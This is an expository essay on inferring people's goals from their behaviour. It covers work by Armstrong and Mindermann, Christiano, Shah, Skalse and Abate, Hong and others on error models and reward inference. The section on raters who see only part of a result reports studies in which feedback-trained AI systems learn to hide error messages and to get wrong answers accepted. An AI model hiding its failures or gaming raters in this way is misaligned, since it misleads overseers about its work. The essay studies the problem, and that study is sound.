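Nobody believes in the mirrored Kasparov, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are ordinary. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds two kings. The five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing this hand very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand wins the money.

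She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. What she should do depends on her goal and on what she thinks he holds:

| Alice's goal | She thinks Bob's hand is weaker | She thinks Bob has the tens |
|---|---|---|
| Win the money | Call | Fold |
| Let Bob win | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice calls in a poker game with Bob. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and have judged his hand from his manner. Calling is sensible in either case, so assuming that she is competent doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

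More evidence would help less than one might expect. Alice may have played hard all evening because Bob would enjoy beating a strong opponent more. If somebody asks her, she has good reasons to hide both an attraction and a poker strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the algorithm she used to decide. She wants money if it computes the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, and she wants Bob if it estimates his chances from his behaviour and calls when they favour him. But the observer would have to know which part of the algorithm represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, and nobody can yet read a human brain that well.

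### Doing better than copying

Someone can predict Alice's next call without knowing her goal, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that acting on her behalf requires knowing it. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still far from solved.

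With such a table, the learner can copy the person exactly. To do better, it must identify which actions were mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." A perfect copy of a chess club player, for example, repeats that player's mistakes. A chess engine can coach the player only because its programmers specified that checkmate wins.

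Machine learning offers little help in separating a person's goal from their limits, because models are usually judged by how accurately they predict, and a model can predict a person's mistakes perfectly while still treating them as things the person wanted to do. Christiano doubted that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing all their behaviour. He made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. He didn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

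### What an observer can assume

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue them.

The most direct assumption is about the goal, for example, that people who enter chess tournaments want to win and that patients want to recover. This rules out the mirrored player, so researchers can infer a player's limits from their errors. Nearly all the planning experiments and chess studies described earlier relied on this assumption. It doesn't help where ordinary people want different things, as with Alice, and it can't identify the rare player who has taken a bribe.

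An observer can use easy problems to learn a player's goal instead of assuming it. Suppose that when a result is one move away, chess players choose the move that serves their goal 99 per cent of the time, whatever the goal is. A player who wants to win is then 99 times as likely to deliver checkmate in one move as a player who wants to lose, and 9,801 times as likely to do so in two games out of two. The observer can then assume the same goal in harder positions and attribute failures there to the player's limits.

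This method assumes that nearly everybody, unlike the mirrored player, gets easy problems right, and that people want the same thing in easy and hard cases. A player who takes every checkmate at the club but is bribed to lose a tournament game breaks the second assumption. Fred breaks the first. Each cigarette is an easy decision that needs no deep search, so an observer using this method would conclude that he simply wants to smoke. Easy problems can help an observer tell goals apart from limits on calculation, but not from temptation.

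Fred could tell the observer that he wants to stop, which would be useful evidence. But speech is behaviour too, and a complete policy includes everything a person would say. The mirrored player insists that he wants to win. To learn from what people say, an observer has to assume that they know their goals fairly well and, unlike Alice, have no strong reason to mislead. Even honest answers about one's own values can change with the order of the questions.

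*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes restricting the planner by expecting people to make rational use of limited computation, and says this "may avoid" the problem. This restriction excludes the mirrored player, whose search works against the goal, and the Kasparov who wants nothing yet spends hours thinking. It doesn't exclude the Kasparov who wants to make exactly the moves he makes, because he always gets what he wants.

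Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this kind of difficulty. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that assigns its highest value to exactly that sequence explains the purchases perfectly. They would treat goals that are too hard to compute as less plausible, but that doesn't exclude this goal, which is trivial to compute. An observer therefore has to restrict goals as well as planners, for example by assuming that chess players care about results and not about particular moves. Restricting goals in this way still doesn't help with Alice, because she uses her resources sensibly under both explanations.

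Resource rationality also needs independent evidence of how much time and effort thinking takes, and people sometimes use their resources badly. An observer who assumed that the people judging moving dots used their time as well as possible would conclude that they cared more about accuracy than they did. The weaker assumption that people use their resources fairly well fits the evidence better, but it allows more combinations of goals and limits to explain the same behaviour.

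Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. This needs care in chess, because a long think often means that the player doesn't know what to do.

### Learning biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a program could learn them (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019). They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A model of random error can't tell whether this student wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

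Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid temptation, or were overconfident or underconfident about where their steps would take them. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for twelve kinds in all.

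A neural network played the part of the planner. In one method, it learned from 7,000 examples in which it knew the rewards, and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In a second method it knew none of the rewards, but first learned to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. A third version left out the imitation step. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over the six kinds of person in each group, the results were:

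| Method | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning, then learns | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

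Learning the biases made the networks more reliable across different kinds of people. But an exact planner did better than any network on people without noise, even though it had no information about their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for people without noise, but the exact planner did much worse than the learning networks on most of the noisy ones.

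After Shah and colleagues moved the walls, the network with no starting point predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's actions, more than any other method did. The network that had started from perfect planning predicted 64 per cent. Yet the more accurate network inferred rewards that were nearly useless. This illustrates Christiano's point that a model can get better at predicting people's actions without getting better at identifying what they want.

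Both successful methods made a normative assumption, either that the observer knows some of the goals or that people plan fairly well. They also assumed that a person has the same bias in every maze, which is a strong assumption because real people may have different habits for different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) continues this approach by learning how behaviour depends on goals instead of assuming it.

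### The cost of a wrong error model

Real observers will always have a somewhat inaccurate model of human error, and testing the model's predictions may not reveal the inaccuracy. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that has the goal right but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily be less accurate. An observer who chose the more accurate model would then infer the wrong goal, and might try to help the person by finding them more boring work.

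Some inaccuracies do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones. Let f be the observer's model of how rewards produce behaviour, and g the way they really do. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R′ such that

f(R′) = g(R)

where R is the true one. The model tolerates the inaccuracy if R′ and R always agree on which policies are best, or, on a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. For example, suppose the observer assumes softmax choice with β = 1 when the true β is 5. The observer infers rewards five times too large, but this doesn't change the order of any two policies. Getting someone's overall reliability wrong is therefore harmless in this respect.

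Systematic errors are more serious. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises a theorem by Skalse and Abate as showing that the softmax model leads to the right optimal policies only if people take optimal actions most often. The player with the shallow search does not meet this condition, because they usually make the losing move. An observer who assumes softmax choice with β = 3 and watches the player face this choice repeatedly will conclude that the player values the losing move 0.3 higher than the other, and will become more confident of this with more data.

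Small inaccuracies can matter too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a very wide class of models can't guarantee sound inferences if the observer is even slightly wrong about how the person behaves, how much they discount the future, or how actions change the world. Nothing in these models prevents a small inaccuracy from leading to a large mistake, though this doesn't mean that small inaccuracies usually do.

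*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be as close as you like to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but departs from it on precisely the actions that the observer happens to see. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

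The good news needs an extra condition, which roughly means that making something more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. If θ stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ′ for the observer's estimate, then

average of ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and c is a constant that depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the rewards. Halving D halves the largest average error that the formula allows, so a more accurate model of people's behaviour gives a tighter bound on the error in inferring their goals.

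The guarantee can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on D for an observer who misjudges how much a person discounts the future. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and an observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.9 when it is 0.8, the bound is 40. Predicting all four actions with equal probability would keep D below 1.4.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues started with a model of nearly perfect flying and gradually mixed in the players' real behaviour. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, with no sudden failures. But each change made the model more accurate,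 and someone guessing at a person's biases doesn't know which changes will do that. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the true model of the person, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

### Raters who see only part of the result

Companies that train AI systems on human feedback face the same difficulty. A rater compares two answers, and the training program infers how good each one is, usually by assuming that the rater makes a softmax choice between them. If the rater misses something, the program may treat the error as a preference.

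Suppose one AI system installs software successfully 70 per cent of the time and reports its failures, while another succeeds 60 per cent of the time and hides the error messages. A rater who sees only the screen counts 70 successes in 100 attempts for the first system and 100 for the second. A program that assumes the rater saw everything will infer that the rater likes failed installations as long as the error messages are hidden.

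In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues proved that this kind of training can produce systems that hide their failures or waste effort on making a good impression. They also found that a program that knows what the raters saw can sometimes work out what they want, but in other realistic cases several goals still fit the raters' feedback. That year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested people who had only a few minutes to check a language model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of its wrong answers. The raters could reward only what they managed to check, so limited time had the same effect here as seeing only part of what a system did.

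### When imperfection helps the observer

Human error can also make goals easier to infer. A perfect chooser who prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, whether the preference is strong or slight. A softmax chooser with β = 1 takes tea 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more than coffee, and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more. An observer who knows β can therefore learn how strong the preference is from how often the person chooses coffee.

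Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with systematic errors. In one of their simulations, a driver wants to merge into traffic, and an observer must infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. One who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but swings off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The observer's typical probability for the correct reward function stayed at 25 per cent, no better than a guess, with the far-sighted driver, but rose to 50 per cent with the short-sighted one.

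Inferring a person's goal from their behaviour works only if the observer has a good model of their errors. Chan and colleagues found that, in small random decision problems, an observer who treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy often did worse than one who kept their initial guess. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. This supports modelling particular limits even when nobody can measure them exactly. But the people in all these tests were simulated, and each had a single, clearly defined bias.

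Uncertainty about the world can help as well. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating costs c(1 − q) on average and not treating costs (1 − c)q. The doctor should treat when

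q ≥ c

If the tests were always conclusive, every sensible doctor would treat exactly the patients who needed treatment, and we couldn't infer c from their decisions. When the tests are uncertain, a doctor who treats patients with a 12 per cent chance of a heart attack, but not those with an 8 per cent chance, has a c of about 0.1, and so considers a missed heart attack about nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and c isn't too close to 0 or 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence.

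The method can also allow for limits. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but use them as well as possible. If the observer knows which measurements the doctor uses, the same formula gives the number of decisions needed. If not, Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can often still work out c, but this takes many more decisions, and some technical conditions have to hold.

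Laidlaw and Russell's doctor has a limit that the observer can describe, and makes good use of the information that gets through. They also assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one. This assumption rules out a doctor who wants patients to die but keeps curing them by mistake, which no record of the doctor's decisions could do.
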